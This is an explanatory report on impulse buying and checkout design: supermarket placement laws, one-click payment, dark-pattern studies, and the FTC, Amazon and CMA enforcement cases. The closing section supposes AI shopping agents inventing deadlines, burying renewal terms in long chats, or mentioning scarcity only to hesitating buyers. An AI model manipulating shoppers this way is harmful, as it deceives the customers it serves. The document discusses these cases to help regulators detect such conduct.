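England made the previously voluntary restrictions law in October 2022. The rules cover packaged foods high in fat, sugar or salt in 13 categories. According to *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis* (2025), larger shops may no longer put these foods within two metres of a checkout or queue, at the end of an aisle, or near the entrance. Small shops are exempt, as are businesses with fewer than 50 employees and specialists such as chocolatiers.

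Shops largely complied. Ingredients Network's *HFSS product placement regulation hits unhealthy food displays* (2025) reports that the restricted foods fell from 38% to 6% of display space in the locations the law covers. That figure comes from NatCen's *HFSS Display in Supermarkets* (2025). NatCen had trouble recruiting stores, and its sample of 23 from four chains is too small to represent the country.

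Sales fell by much less than display space did. The University of Leeds' *Positive impact of supermarket junk food restrictions revealed* summarises an analysis of store sales from three of the four largest supermarket chains. Restricted products fell from 20 of every 100 items sold before the law to 19 afterwards, which the researchers estimate is two million fewer restricted items sold a day. IGD, a grocery industry body that worked on the project, reports that the restricted share of sales by weight fell by 0.63 percentage points.

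One item in 20 is a fall of about 5%, compared with 17% in the earlier British study, but the two percentages cover different products. The Leeds researchers counted every restricted product in the store, including ones that shoppers don't pick up on the way to the till, such as family packs of cereal and frozen pizza. Ejlerskov and colleagues counted only small packs of three kinds of snack that shops often put at the till.

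The timing is evidence that the law caused the fall. Sales dropped in a single step when it took effect, then followed their earlier trend at a lower level. The researchers point out that rising food prices would have reduced sales gradually. But the step was clear at only two of the three chains, with no significant change at the third. Scotland and Wales had no such law and might have served as a comparison, but some chains rearranged their stores there too.

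Changes to recipes complicate the result further. Three of the four retailers told the researchers that the law had affected their plans to reformulate products. If a manufacturer takes enough sugar out of a cereal bar, the bar is no longer restricted, so sales of restricted products fall even if customers keep buying it. The change may be good for their health, but that fall in sales is not evidence that a product's location affects what people buy.

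Shops also made room for the restricted food by lengthening aisles and putting up free-standing displays where the law allowed them. Some filled the ends of aisles with alcohol. More than half of the shoppers in a survey had not noticed any change, and 73% did not expect the law to affect what they bought. Similar numbers thought it would have more effect on other people who did not plan their shopping.

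In March 2021, before England acted, Berkeley, California, became the first place in the world to set nutritional standards for checkout food. Perris, also in California, followed in 2024. For *Food Environment After Implementation of a Healthy Checkout Policy*, Falbe, Marinello and colleagues (2024) photographed the checkouts of 23 Berkeley stores and 75 stores in three similar cities, just before the ordinance took effect and again a year later. The share of products on display that met the standard rose from 53% to 83% in Berkeley and barely changed in the other cities. Sweets fell from 30% of the food and drink at Berkeley's checkouts to 6%.

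The Berkeley study has a better comparison group than the English one, but it measured only what the shops displayed. Much of the improvement came from replacing food with things like batteries or magazines, which the ordinance allows at any price. A shopper who would have spent $2 on sweets may now spend $6 on a magazine. The ordinance aims to protect health, but a rule against exploiting impulse would have to consider what replaced the sweets.

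### Removing steps from online payment

England's law also covers websites. British Baker, a trade magazine, lists online entry pages, shopping baskets and payment pages among the restricted locations. But the Leeds evaluation leaves out online sales, so it doesn't show whether taking biscuits off a payment page works as well as moving them away from a till.

Online shops can also make paying easier. With one-click ordering, the shop stores the customer's card and address, so the customer can buy something without having to look at a total or find their wallet. Amazon patented the method in 1999, and other American retailers could use it freely once the patent expired in 2017.

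*Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (Murat Unal and Young-Hoon Park, 2023) estimated that customers of an online retailer increased their spending by an average of 28.5% after they began to use one-click buying. They also visited the site more, so they were not just completing purchases they would previously have abandoned at the payment page. The easier checkout seems to have made the shop itself more attractive.

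Those customers chose to turn the feature on. People who expect to buy more from a site have more reason to save their details there, and that difference is hard to remove completely with statistics. It is therefore safer to treat 28.5% as an upper estimate for people in general.

Card replacements provide a cleaner test of the effect of stored cards. Banks replace cards that have expired or been lost, so the timing has little to do with how much a customer values a streaming service. *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, uses these replacements and finds that cancellations jumped when subscribers had to supply a new card number. It estimates that inattention raised the revenue of the services studied by between 14% and more than 200%, compared with what they would earn if every customer actively decided whether to renew.

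The study shows that many people keep paying for a subscription only because nothing makes them decide whether to continue. A forgotten subscription is nearly the opposite of an impulse purchase, since the customer feels no urge to buy, but in both cases a stored card lets the customer pay without stopping to think about it.

Part of the effect may come from how payment feels. In an experiment that Drazen Prelec and Duncan Simester published in 2001, business students who were to pay by credit card bid about twice as much for basketball tickets as those who were to pay in cash. But in 2024, Lachlan Schomburgk and colleagues pooled 71 papers on cashless payment and found that it raised spending only slightly on average. The one-click result is therefore probably due more to saved time and effort than to painless payment.

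Convenience alone produces these effects, even on sites that don't deceive or pressure anyone. Deceptive checkout designs add to them. An agent such as Muse can also do the searching for its user.

### Extra purchases and moved purchases

Suppose a supermarket clears the chocolate from its tills and sells 100 fewer bars at the tills that week. Some customers will have bought a bar from the confectionery aisle instead, and others will have bought one at the petrol station or waited until their next visit. Only the rest of the 100 were extra purchases, which people would not have made without chocolate beside the till. A shop gains almost as much from taking a competitor's sale as from an extra purchase, but only the extra purchase raises the customer's total spending.

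The British studies account fairly well for shoppers who buy the same food elsewhere in the store. Ejlerskov and colleagues counted small packs from anywhere in the shop, so buying a bar in the aisle instead of at the till did not change their result. They did not count larger packs, and a customer who doesn't buy a single bar at the till may buy a multipack on the next trip. The Leeds figures include packs of every size, and the drop was still visible after shops had moved the restricted food to other parts of the store.

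Delayed purchases are also unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the display had only led people to buy chocolate a few days early, sales would have dipped when it disappeared and then returned to normal. In England, they stayed at the lower level. The evidence from the voluntary policies is weaker, because the fall after a year depended on which chains were used for comparison.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what people buy at other shops. Neither British study tracked customers' purchases at newsagents or petrol stations, and England's law exempts many of the small shops where people buy a snack to eat right away. The one-click study has the same gap because it covered a single retailer. Some of the 28.5% may be money that customers used to spend on similar goods at another site where they had to type in a card number.

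Subscriptions are easier to interpret. A person who cancels a streaming service when a card expires may switch to another, but someone who had forgotten the subscription was not using it, so those payments were extra spending.

Researchers could use existing records to settle whether people bought chocolate elsewhere after one shop removed it from the till. The households in Ejlerskov and colleagues' panel scanned the food they brought home from every shop, in every pack size, and recorded where they had bought it. The researchers had only the totals for each supermarket chain, so they could not track what individual households did.

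## Dark patterns at the checkout and how well they work

An online shop can change its checkout in an afternoon, show two versions to different customers and keep the one that sells more. Some of the versions it keeps use dark patterns, interface designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct people so that they make choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for website tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they never meant to.

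### Seven designs and the choices they act on

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) collected examples from real shops, which may have changed their pages since. The table shows one screen for each of seven designs and the choice each design mainly affects: whether to buy, what to buy or whether to pay now.

| Design | A screen from a real shop | Choice it mainly acts on |
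|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | JustFab showed a 60-minute clock beside an offer that was still available after the hour ran out | Whether to pay now |
| Low-stock claim | 6pm displayed "Only 3 left in stock" once the shopper had picked a version of the product | Whether to pay now |
| Item added to the basket | Avas Flowers added a $3.99 greeting card for a shopper who had asked for no card | Whether to buy the extra |
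| Pre-ticked box | Cellular Outfitter ticked the box for an extra, such as a USB charger, in advance | Whether to buy the extra |
| Fee revealed late | ProFlowers added $2.99 for "Care & Handling" on the last step | What to buy, and from whom |
| Refusal button that shames | To turn down a discount, the shopper had to click "No thanks, I like paying full price" | Whether to accept the offer |
| Subscription offered before payment | WSJ Wine sold an $89 "Advantage" service that looked like a single payment but renewed every year | Whether to subscribe |

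Timers and low-stock claims convince someone who would have thought about a purchase overnight that the discount or the last item will be gone by morning. The shopper has less time to look at other shops, so the pressure can also affect what they buy. Some sites put a timer on the basket itself and warn that its contents will expire in ten minutes.

Added items and pre-ticked boxes work even when the buyer feels no urge, because people tend to leave things as they find them and a hurried buyer may not reread the basket before paying. The same inertia can change which product people buy. 1-800-Flowers selected its largest bouquet by default, so anyone who wanted a smaller one had to switch.

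A fee revealed late in the checkout raises the price after the shopper has chosen an item and perhaps typed in an address. Many people will pay it to avoid starting again somewhere else. It also makes shops harder to compare, because shoppers can't tell which one is cheaper without going most of the way through both checkouts.

Mathur and colleagues found shaming buttons mostly on pop-ups that offered a discount for an email address. A shopper who refuses the offer may still buy the product. But a shop can put the same wording on an offer of insurance or membership, and a chatbot can use similar language in conversation.

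Subscription offers benefit from appearing between the basket and the payment page, where people are trying to finish and a large button that accepts the offer can look like the way forward. American regulators brought a case against Amazon over its offers of Prime membership during checkout. *Deception by Design* (2026) describes a similar sequence on a McDonald's ordering kiosk. The researchers took the most prominent or default option on every screen, as a customer in a hurry might. After putting together a meal, they saw offers of additional items and a request for a donation.

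### How common these designs are

Mathur and colleagues used a program to collect and search the text of product, basket and checkout pages on about 11,000 popular shopping sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those searched. Low-stock claims (632) and countdown timers (393) made up more than half of the patterns. They also found 169 buttons that shamed shoppers for declining an offer, but only 14 hidden subscriptions, 7 cases of items added to the basket without the shopper asking (including through pre-ticked boxes) and 5 cases of fees revealed late in the checkout.

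The smallest numbers are the least reliable. In a trial, the program reached the checkout from only 66 of 100 product pages. Shops often reveal fees only after the customer has entered delivery details, so the program probably missed many of them.

To find out which messages were false, the researchers had the program revisit the sites every four hours for five days. They could show that 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive, because the clock restarted or the offer continued after time ran out, but only 17 of the 632 low-stock claims. Sixteen of those 17 sites reduced the stock figure on a fixed schedule, and the other generated it at random. Eight used ready-made software to produce the figures. The researchers excluded every site whose stock figure stayed the same between visits, so they would have missed a site that always claimed to have three items left.

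Later surveys report much higher rates. In January 2023, the European Commission and national consumer authorities reported that 148 of 399 online shops had at least one of three dark patterns. In 2024, the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, a group of national authorities, reported at least one dark pattern on 76% of 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. A 2022 European Commission study, quoted by the website Deceptive Patterns, found the highest rate, with dark patterns on 97% of the most popular sites and apps in the EU.

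The figures of 11% of sites and, three years later, 97% are not directly comparable, because the surveys used different samples and definitions. Mathur and colleagues covered thousands of shops but looked only at text. The later surveys covered fewer sites, and the 2022 study also counted practices such as repeated requests and difficult cancellation. Fake timers are easier to compare, since a countdown that restarts is false under any definition. Mathur and colleagues found them on about 1% of sites, and the 2023 sweep found them on 42 of 399, or about 11%. The difference could reflect a real increase, or the authorities may have picked shops they already suspected.

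### What impulse buyers asked for

Many features that encourage impulse buying are not dark patterns. Moser, Schoenebeck and Resnick (2019), in *Impulse Buying*, examined 200 leading American shopping sites for features that might encourage it. They found an average of 19 per site, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Online retailer tactics and impulse buying* (2019). But their list includes discounts, customer reviews and the right to return a product. An honest returns policy may well lead people to buy on a whim, but it also lets them undo the purchase. The count is a fair measure of how hard these sites sell, but it doesn't measure how many features exploit anyone or how much each adds to sales.

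Moser and colleagues also surveyed 151 people who bought on impulse online and asked what would help them resist. Respondents wanted tools that would make them think before buying, hold them to a spending limit or postpone the purchase. They also wanted checkouts that took more effort and made the cost more obvious. One-click ordering does the opposite, and shops have little reason to give it up. The researchers thought that such tools would be hard to build without retailers' cooperation and that regulation might be necessary. However, people gave these answers in a survey, and some of them might switch the tool off in the middle of an urge.

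### Experiments on signing up

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested whole sequences of screens on nearly 2,000 Americans. After a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants that they had been signed up for identity theft protection. Unless they declined now, the service would be free for six months and then charge them monthly.

One group could accept or decline on a single, neutral screen, and 11% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept button was marked "recommended", and refusing meant going to another screen and stating that they did not want to protect their data. Acceptance rose to 26%. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, which added a confusing final question and several pages of information that people could not skip quickly. In that group, 42% accepted. The aggressive version made people angry, but the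 mild one did not, so a company that cares about its reputation might prefer the mild version even though it wins fewer customers.

A second experiment tested the designs separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal tedious worked best. Emotional wording and messages about what other people were doing had moderate effects, and messages telling people to act immediately had no effect.

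*SusBench* (2025) reports a similar result among 29 regular online shoppers, who did 10 to 20 shopping tasks without knowing that the researchers had inserted dark patterns into the pages. They were most likely to fall for pre-selected options, confusing wording and hidden information, and mostly resisted the more obvious designs. The group was small and young (median age 25), and the shopping was simulated.

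These results don't fit well with the idea that dark patterns mainly exploit impulse. The most effective designs keep people from noticing what they are agreeing to, or wear them down until they agree, so they would work even on someone who didn't want the product. But few people feel a sudden urge to buy identity-theft protection, so a false deadline had very little impulse to exploit. The same message might work better for a product that people often buy on impulse, such as shoes.

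It is also unclear whether the participants thought they would have to pay. When Luguri and Strahilevitz used dark patterns, the price of the service did not affect how many people accepted it. One explanation is that dark patterns stop people from thinking about cost. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another, that the participants did not believe they would be charged.

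Zac and colleagues therefore added a payment page. They asked people in Britain to review the website of a fictional investment product called BeanStocks, then offered to sell it to them for at least £10. People who accepted went to the payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The experiment stopped before anyone entered full card details. The final sample was 2,252 people, including a group whose results the researchers discarded because of a technical fault.

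| How the offer looked | Clicked through to payment | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice to accept or reject | 49% | 8% |
| Reject button in pale grey | 70% | 15% |
| Two screens with no button to decline | 61% | 10% |
| Wording that shamed people for refusing | 55% | 11% |

All three designs brought more people to the payment page. Once there, only the group with the grey button was clearly more likely to pay than the group with the plain offer. Zac and colleagues conclude that a payment step weakens dark patterns, and that people are more vulnerable on sites that already hold their card details.

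The numbers only partly support the first conclusion. For every 100 people, the grey button led 22 more to click through but only 7 more to choose an amount, so the payment page did reduce the number affected. But the page put off most people in every group, and the grey button still nearly doubled the share who went on to pay. The evidence about saved cards is weaker. People who clicked "proceed to payment" knew they could back out, whereas someone with a saved card may know that the next click will cost them money. An experiment on one-click buying would have to make that click final.

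Both experiments tested whether some groups were easier to mislead, but their results differed. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Zac and colleagues found no such difference by education or income, and only some evidence that older people were more susceptible.

Paying attention may not be enough to protect consumers from dark patterns. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up study in which Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and two co-authors told people to choose the most private settings they could on a video-streaming site. Dark patterns still led many of them to give up data. The study was about privacy settings, though, and people may be more careful with money.

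### Late fees at a ticket site

Until 2015, the ticket resale website StubHub showed customers the full price from the start, including fees of roughly 15%. It then ran an experiment on real purchases in which randomly chosen customers saw the fees only when they were about to pay. In *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021), Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed the results for several million users. According to Deceptive Patterns, the main finding was that people who did not see the fees at the start spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase.

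For every 100 people who would have bought tickets when shown the full price upfront, 114 bought them when the fees came late. Total spending rose by more than the number of buyers did, so the average buyer also spent about 6% more. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the change in revenue to people choosing better tickets.

This is much better evidence than a survey about an invented product, and it would be hard to explain as a quirk of people who take part in online studies. But it is not clearly evidence about impulse. Blake and colleagues found that hiding the fees made prices difficult to compare, which could mislead even a calm buyer who had planned for weeks to see a concert. Higher sales also do not show that buyers regretted their tickets, although the researchers conclude that people spent more than they otherwise would have.

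### Whether scarcity messages create an urge

In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked people directly about their urge to buy. In the first experiment, about 1,200 people read about red yeast rice, a supplement that supposedly lowers cholesterol. Some then saw that only five were left, some saw that it was in high demand, and some read a positive review. A control group saw a recommendation for an unrelated product. Everyone rated their urge to buy the supplement from one to seven.

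The control group averaged 3.78, and the other three groups averaged between 4.22 and 4.38. This difference of about half a point is small, given that people typically differed from their own group's average by about two points. The control group is also a poor comparison because its members had just been looking at a different product. That may have taken their minds off the supplement, so part of the difference may come from the other groups' attention staying on it.

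The second experiment offered ten popular products, including a blender and a laptop backpack. About 2,000 people picked the one they most wanted, and some then saw a scarcity message or a review. This time the messages made no significant difference. Sin and colleagues suggest that people already had opinions about familiar products, or owned one. If so, scarcity messages may matter most when people know little about what they are buying. But nobody in either experiment bought anything, and people's ratings of their urge to buy are only a rough guide to what they would do with their own money. Sin and colleagues cite a field experiment by Wu and co-authors in which messages about limited time and limited quantity increased impulse purchases.

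The second experiment mainly tested ways to reduce the urge to buy. One group watched a two-minute video before continuing, another listed three reasons for and against the purchase, and a third counted the ones in a grid of ones and zeros. Among people who had seen a limited-time message, the urge averaged 5.30 with no task, 4.32 after the video, and between 4.6 and 4.7 after the other two tasks. None of the three tasks had a statistically significant effect on the urge among people who had seen a message that only five items were left.

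The evidence that different messages need different remedies is thin. Counting ones lowered the urge by 0.60 among people who had seen the limited-time message, which was statistically significant, and by 0.57 among those who had seen the low-stock message, which was not. With about 100 people in each group, the difference between the two effects could easily be chance.

A bigger flaw in the comparison is that people who did a task rated their urge to buy before and after it, while those without a task rated theirs only once. Some of the fall may have come from the passing of time or from answering the same question twice. The urge also fell among people who had seen no dark pattern. A pause may well help people resist a purchase, but this experiment doesn't show that it undoes the effect of a misleading message.

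Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues tested a simpler remedy in *The transaction test* (2026), using choices that affected how much participants earned. They asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much keeping their data private was worth to them. Each person then chose between two entertainment packages that differed only in price and in whether the company sold their data. The researchers set the discount for giving up the data €2.50 below each person's stated value, so taking it was a mistake by that person's own figures.

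On a plain page, 38% of people made this mistake, compared with 47% on a page with dark patterns. The figure was still 47% when the researchers showed people a summary of their choice and asked them to confirm or change it. Many buyer's agents, including Meta's Muse, also ask for approval before they pay. If people approve purchases without checking them, that step will catch fewer mistakes than it appears to.

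### True scarcity and manipulative scarcity

A shop that has only two coats left may help customers by saying so, since someone who has wanted one for weeks would be annoyed to miss it for lack of warning. Moser and colleagues count "arrives tomorrow if you order by 3pm" among the urgency messages that may encourage impulse buying, but it is also useful to anyone who needs a present for the weekend.

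Researchers do not agree on what counts as a dark pattern. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 papers and found no consistent definition. Mathur and colleagues counted all 393 countdown timers as dark patterns, including those they could not show to be false, because they argued that a clock creates a sense of urgency that some shoppers don't notice. In Sin and colleagues' second experiment, one of the "dark patterns" was a real customer review from Amazon. Definitions this broad would also include many honest sales practices.

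A true message can still mislead, so banning only false messages, though simpler, would leave some misleading ones in place. Mathur and colleagues found that 6pm showed low-stock messages for nearly all its products. The numbers may have been correct if the shop kept only a few of each item and reordered often, but a shopper who reads "Only 3 left" will reasonably think the item is selling out. Mattress Firm put a countdown clock on a flash sale in which most of the discounted products stayed the same from one day to the next. Even if each sale ended on time, customers lost little by missing one. An AI agent with access to the true stock level could also mention it only to customers who were hesitating.

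As with the late-night discount, we can ask whether the seller would still use these messages if buyers were certain to judge the purchase the same way tomorrow. A shop would still announce its delivery deadline, because the van leaves at a fixed time, but it would have much less reason to run a flash sale that never really ends.

Outsiders seldom know a shop's reasons, but they can measure how its messages affect people's choices. Bogliacino and colleagues argue that higher sales alone don't prove manipulation, because a good design may help people find what they want. In a second experiment, they assigned each participant a value for privacy and paid them according to their choices. Emotional wording and a coloured button raised mistakes by 18 percentage points when they favoured the worse package, and reduced mistakes by 15 points when they favoured the better one.

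Regulators could test a scarcity message in this way, although assigned values leave out the excitement of wanting a particular coat. The test also adds everyone's mistakes together, so a message can pass even if it harms some shoppers. Suppose that on a plain page, 10 people in 100 miss a coat that was worth the price to them, and 10 buy one that was not. A message that two are left might stop eight of the first group from waiting too long but lead five more people into a bad purchase. Total mistakes would fall from 20 to 17, and the message would pass. A false message could produce the same figures, so someone would still have to check how many coats were in stock.

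## How regulators have acted against checkout design

Regulators seldom have to run an experiment like that to win a checkout case. They have mostly relied on simpler facts, such as a price missing from a page, a box the shop ticked in advance or a one-day sale still running on the second day. The largest case concerned Amazon, which offered Prime membership to people trying to pay for something else.

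The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 under two statutes. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in general. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, known as ROSCA, covers online offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels is a common example. ROSCA allows these offers only if the company does three things:

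1. It clearly discloses all the important terms before it obtains the customer's billing information.
2. It gets the customer's express informed consent before charging them.
3. It provides a simple way to stop the charges.

### The Prime offer inside Amazon's checkout

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) describes Amazon's checkout screen by screen. Amazon showed every shopper without Prime at least one offer to join before they could place an order. Membership cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and these fees brought in $25 billion annually.

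One of the offers took up a whole page, and shoppers had to accept or decline it to continue. In 2018, the page had an orange button at the bottom right labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper never completed the order. To decline, the shopper had to click a blue link at the bottom left labelled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the foot of the page.

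Another version of the checkout, which Amazon used until 2022, began with the delivery options:

1. Amazon preselected free same-day delivery "with a free trial of Amazon Prime". The page did not give Prime's price or mention that the membership would renew.
2. The shopper chose a payment card. This page did not mention Prime at all, although Amazon would charge the same card when the trial ended.
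3. A further page offered a large, bright button to start the trial and a less prominent way to decline. It gave the monthly price, then $12.99, in smaller type, and put the renewal terms in a block of small text at the bottom.
4. The final page showed the total for the goods, without the price of Prime. Shoppers who had enrolled saw a message congratulating them on their free trial.

A careful shopper could have found the price at the third step, but Amazon already had their card details by then. The price was harder to find on phones, because many people had to scroll past the buttons to reach the terms. In one mobile version, shoppers who wanted to remove Prime from an order had to open a menu and change its quantity from 1 to 0.

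The FTC also accused Amazon of making it hard to cancel Prime. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

### What Amazon's employees wrote

The FTC relied on Amazon's own documents as evidence that customers misunderstood the checkout and that the company knew, since pictures of the checkout can't prove either. A 2019 memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a customer problem. According to the FTC, a senior executive told staff in June of that year to leave the problem alone unless they could fix it without losing subscribers. In late 2020, Amazon's designers and researchers drafted a memo about the company's use of techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". According to another memo, making enrolment clearer was not the "right approach" because it would cause a "shock" to business performance.

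One side's lawyers selected these quotations, and the public complaint blacks out the figures that would show how common accidental sign-ups were. But the last memo is unusually direct evidence of a seller's reasons. A company that expects to lose many subscribers by making a page clearer must think that some of them would not have joined if they had understood the offer.

### The ruling and the settlement

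On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. The order of the screens was enough to establish the violation, so he did not need to decide what shoppers had understood. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that he also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to enforce. The trial began on 22 September and was expected to last 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), but Amazon settled on 25 September.

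Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC called the penalty its largest ever for a rule violation, and estimated that unwanted Prime enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 per person. The $2.5 billion total is about a tenth of the annual Prime fees cited in the complaint.

The settlement used low usage to identify people who had not wanted Prime. It provided automatic refunds of up to $51 to customers who had joined through one of the disputed pages and had used Prime's benefits no more than three times in any 12-month period. Other light users could file a claim. This test is reasonable but imperfect, because it may refund someone who joined willingly and forgot about it, and it excludes anyone who joined by accident and then used the free delivery heavily.

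The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, also governs checkout design. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer say "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must state the cost, the dates of charges, whether the membership renews and how to cancel. Customers must be able to cancel easily, by the same method they used to join. The button for joining must name the membership, as "Join Prime" does, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Amazon said these requirements largely matched what it had been doing for several years, California Insider reported.

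### Was the offer plain enough?

Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and GeekWire reports that the company had argued that Prime's terms were clear and that customers could easily cancel. This argument has some merit, because the disputed page gave the price and shoppers could decline with one click. Anyone who noticed the membership within 30 days could cancel without paying. By late 2022, the page for existing customers also stated, next to the delivery prices, that Prime "auto-renews for just $14.99/month". A person who accepted that offer without reading it may have been careless, and a law that protected everyone from carelessness would make online shopping tedious.

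The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group unrelated to Epic Games, had complained about Amazon's designs more than four years before the settlement. Its *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) describes them as forcing people to give up more money and personal data than they intend. "Forcing" is too strong for a page with a link to decline, but the earlier buttons presented a decision about a subscription as one about delivery. A shopper could understand every word on the button and still not realise they were buying a subscription. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, hidden information was also among the most effective designs.

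That reply works well against the 2018 page but less well against the 2022 one. Because Amazon settled, no jury decided how many of the 35 million people the design had misled.

### Charges from a single button press

The FTC had already brought a case about purchases that took almost no effort. In December 2022, Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that players could buy costumes and other virtual items by pressing a single button, and that the buttons were confusing and inconsistent. Players could be charged when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode, pressed a button while it was loading, or pressed the button next to the preview button. Until 2018, children could also spend money in the game without a parent's approval. The FTC said Epic had ignored more than a million complaints about wrongful charges and locked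 the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

Epic's charges were for single purchases, not subscriptions, so ROSCA did not apply. The FTC relied on the general ban on unfair practices and argued that Epic had charged people without their consent. The settlement prohibits Epic from charging customers unless they have clearly agreed.

Removing friction was central to the case, but the purchases in dispute were not necessarily impulsive. A player who pressed the wrong button, for example, had felt no urge to buy. The settlement does much more for that player than for one who bought a costume on impulse, because the impulsive buyer had consented to the purchase, even if they regretted it a minute later.

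### The cancellation rule that a court struck down

Suing companies one at a time is slow. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general rule, known as "click to cancel", that would have required businesses to disclose a subscription's terms before taking billing details, obtain clear consent to the subscription, and make cancelling as easy as signing up.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The stated reason was procedural. The FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and benefits required for any rule that would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court did not decide that rules about cancellation were beyond the FTC's powers. Bode (2026), in *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*, instead blames judges hostile to regulation.

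ROSCA was unaffected, and Amazon settled under it 11 weeks later. The settlement contains much of what the rule would have required, but it binds only Amazon. Some cities and states have made their own cancellation rules. New York City's took effect on 1 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). Britain will introduce new subscription rules in January 2027.

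### False deadlines and late fees in Britain

British regulators used to need a court to rule that a company had broken consumer law. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide cases itself and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the CMA opened its first eight investigations under these powers, all about online pricing, and sent warning letters to 100 other businesses. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had settled seven of the eight by October 2026.

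| Company | What shoppers saw | What the CMA could check | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks Electrical | Paid recycling and unwrapping services, already selected | Whether the customer had chosen them | £720,000 |
| StubHub | Ticket prices without the compulsory fees | Whether the first price was the full price | Nearly £900,000 |
| Wayfair | A "24-hour flash sale" | The price after the sale had ended | £4.8 million |
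| Appliances Direct | Banners for limited-time deals | Whether the same discount codes came back | £1.2 million |

StubHub ran the experiment on late fees. Young (2026) reports in *StubHub stung for nearly £900k* that the company must also refund more than 50,000 customers. In November 2026, the CMA provisionally found that StubHub's rival viagogo had also added fees late, but viagogo can still contest this.

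According to CMA figures, Marks Electrical must refund about £600,000 to nearly 40,000 customers, an average of £15 each. Its fine would have been £1.2 million without a 40% discount for admitting the offence and settling early. Even with the discount, the fine and refunds together come to more than twice the refunds alone. A shop that expected to be caught would therefore lose money by preselecting extras, but one that thought its chance of being caught was below a half might still try it.

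The flash-sale cases are the ones most directly about impulse buying. Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026) reports that some of Wayfair's products were available at the same price or lower after the supposed 24 hours. The Act bans sellers from using false time limits to get an immediate decision, so the CMA doesn't need to prove that the banner changed what anyone bought. That would be difficult because experiments on urgency messages have had mixed results. But the ban doesn't cover genuine 24-hour sales, even if they hurry people.

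### From a fixed screen to a conversation

The American and British cases mostly depend on whether the customer saw the terms before paying, agreed to the charge and could easily refuse. These tests work well for a fixed screen because a regulator can save a picture of it, count the clicks and show a judge where the price was. One picture is also evidence about every sale to a customer who saw the same page.

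This approach was already hard to apply to Amazon's checkout, which varied with the device, whether the shopper had an account, and whether they had declined Prime before. The FTC needed dozens of paragraphs to describe a handful of versions, and an AI agent can write something different for every customer.

| Legal test | Evidence from a screen | Evidence from a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before payment | Where the price and renewal terms appear, and on which page | Whether the agent told this buyer the terms, and how much it said afterwards |
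| Consent | The wording of the button, and whether a box was already ticked | What the buyer meant by "sounds good" |
| Ease of refusal | The size and wording of the option to decline | Whether the agent accepted a "no" or kept returning to the offer |

Suppose an agent mentions that a membership renews at $15 a month, then chats about delivery and recipes for 20 messages before asking, "Shall I set that up for you?" The buyer was told the terms before agreeing but may have forgotten them. Stored cards create a further problem, because the ruling against Amazon depended on whether it had disclosed the terms before taking billing details. An agent that has held someone's card for months has those details before it makes any offer, so courts would have to decide how the requirement applies.

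Transcripts could be better evidence than checkout screens in one respect, because they record the exact words each buyer read. But the company usually holds them, and a single bad transcript proves only one bad sale. If an agent invented a deadline in 3% of its conversations, an investigator who posed as a customer 20 times would have about a 54% chance of never seeing one.

Investigators might do better to demand the system prompt. An instruction to say that every discount ends tonight is fixed text that could serve as evidence, as Amazon's memos did. The prompt would not help if the agent had learned the tactic from sales data rather than from a written instruction.

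Existing rules on checkout design are easier to apply to AI agents than the methods used to prove violations. When Meta launched Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) stated that the same consumer protection rules apply to AI agents as to any other product. A false deadline is therefore as unlawful in a chat as it is on a banner. Parts of India's 2023 guidelines on dark patterns are already broad enough to cover conversation. They list 13 practices, including "confirm shaming", which they define as using a phrase, video, audio or other means to make someone feel fear, shame, ridicule or guilt. An agent could do that without showing a button. The European Commission has proposed new EU rules on dark patterns in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

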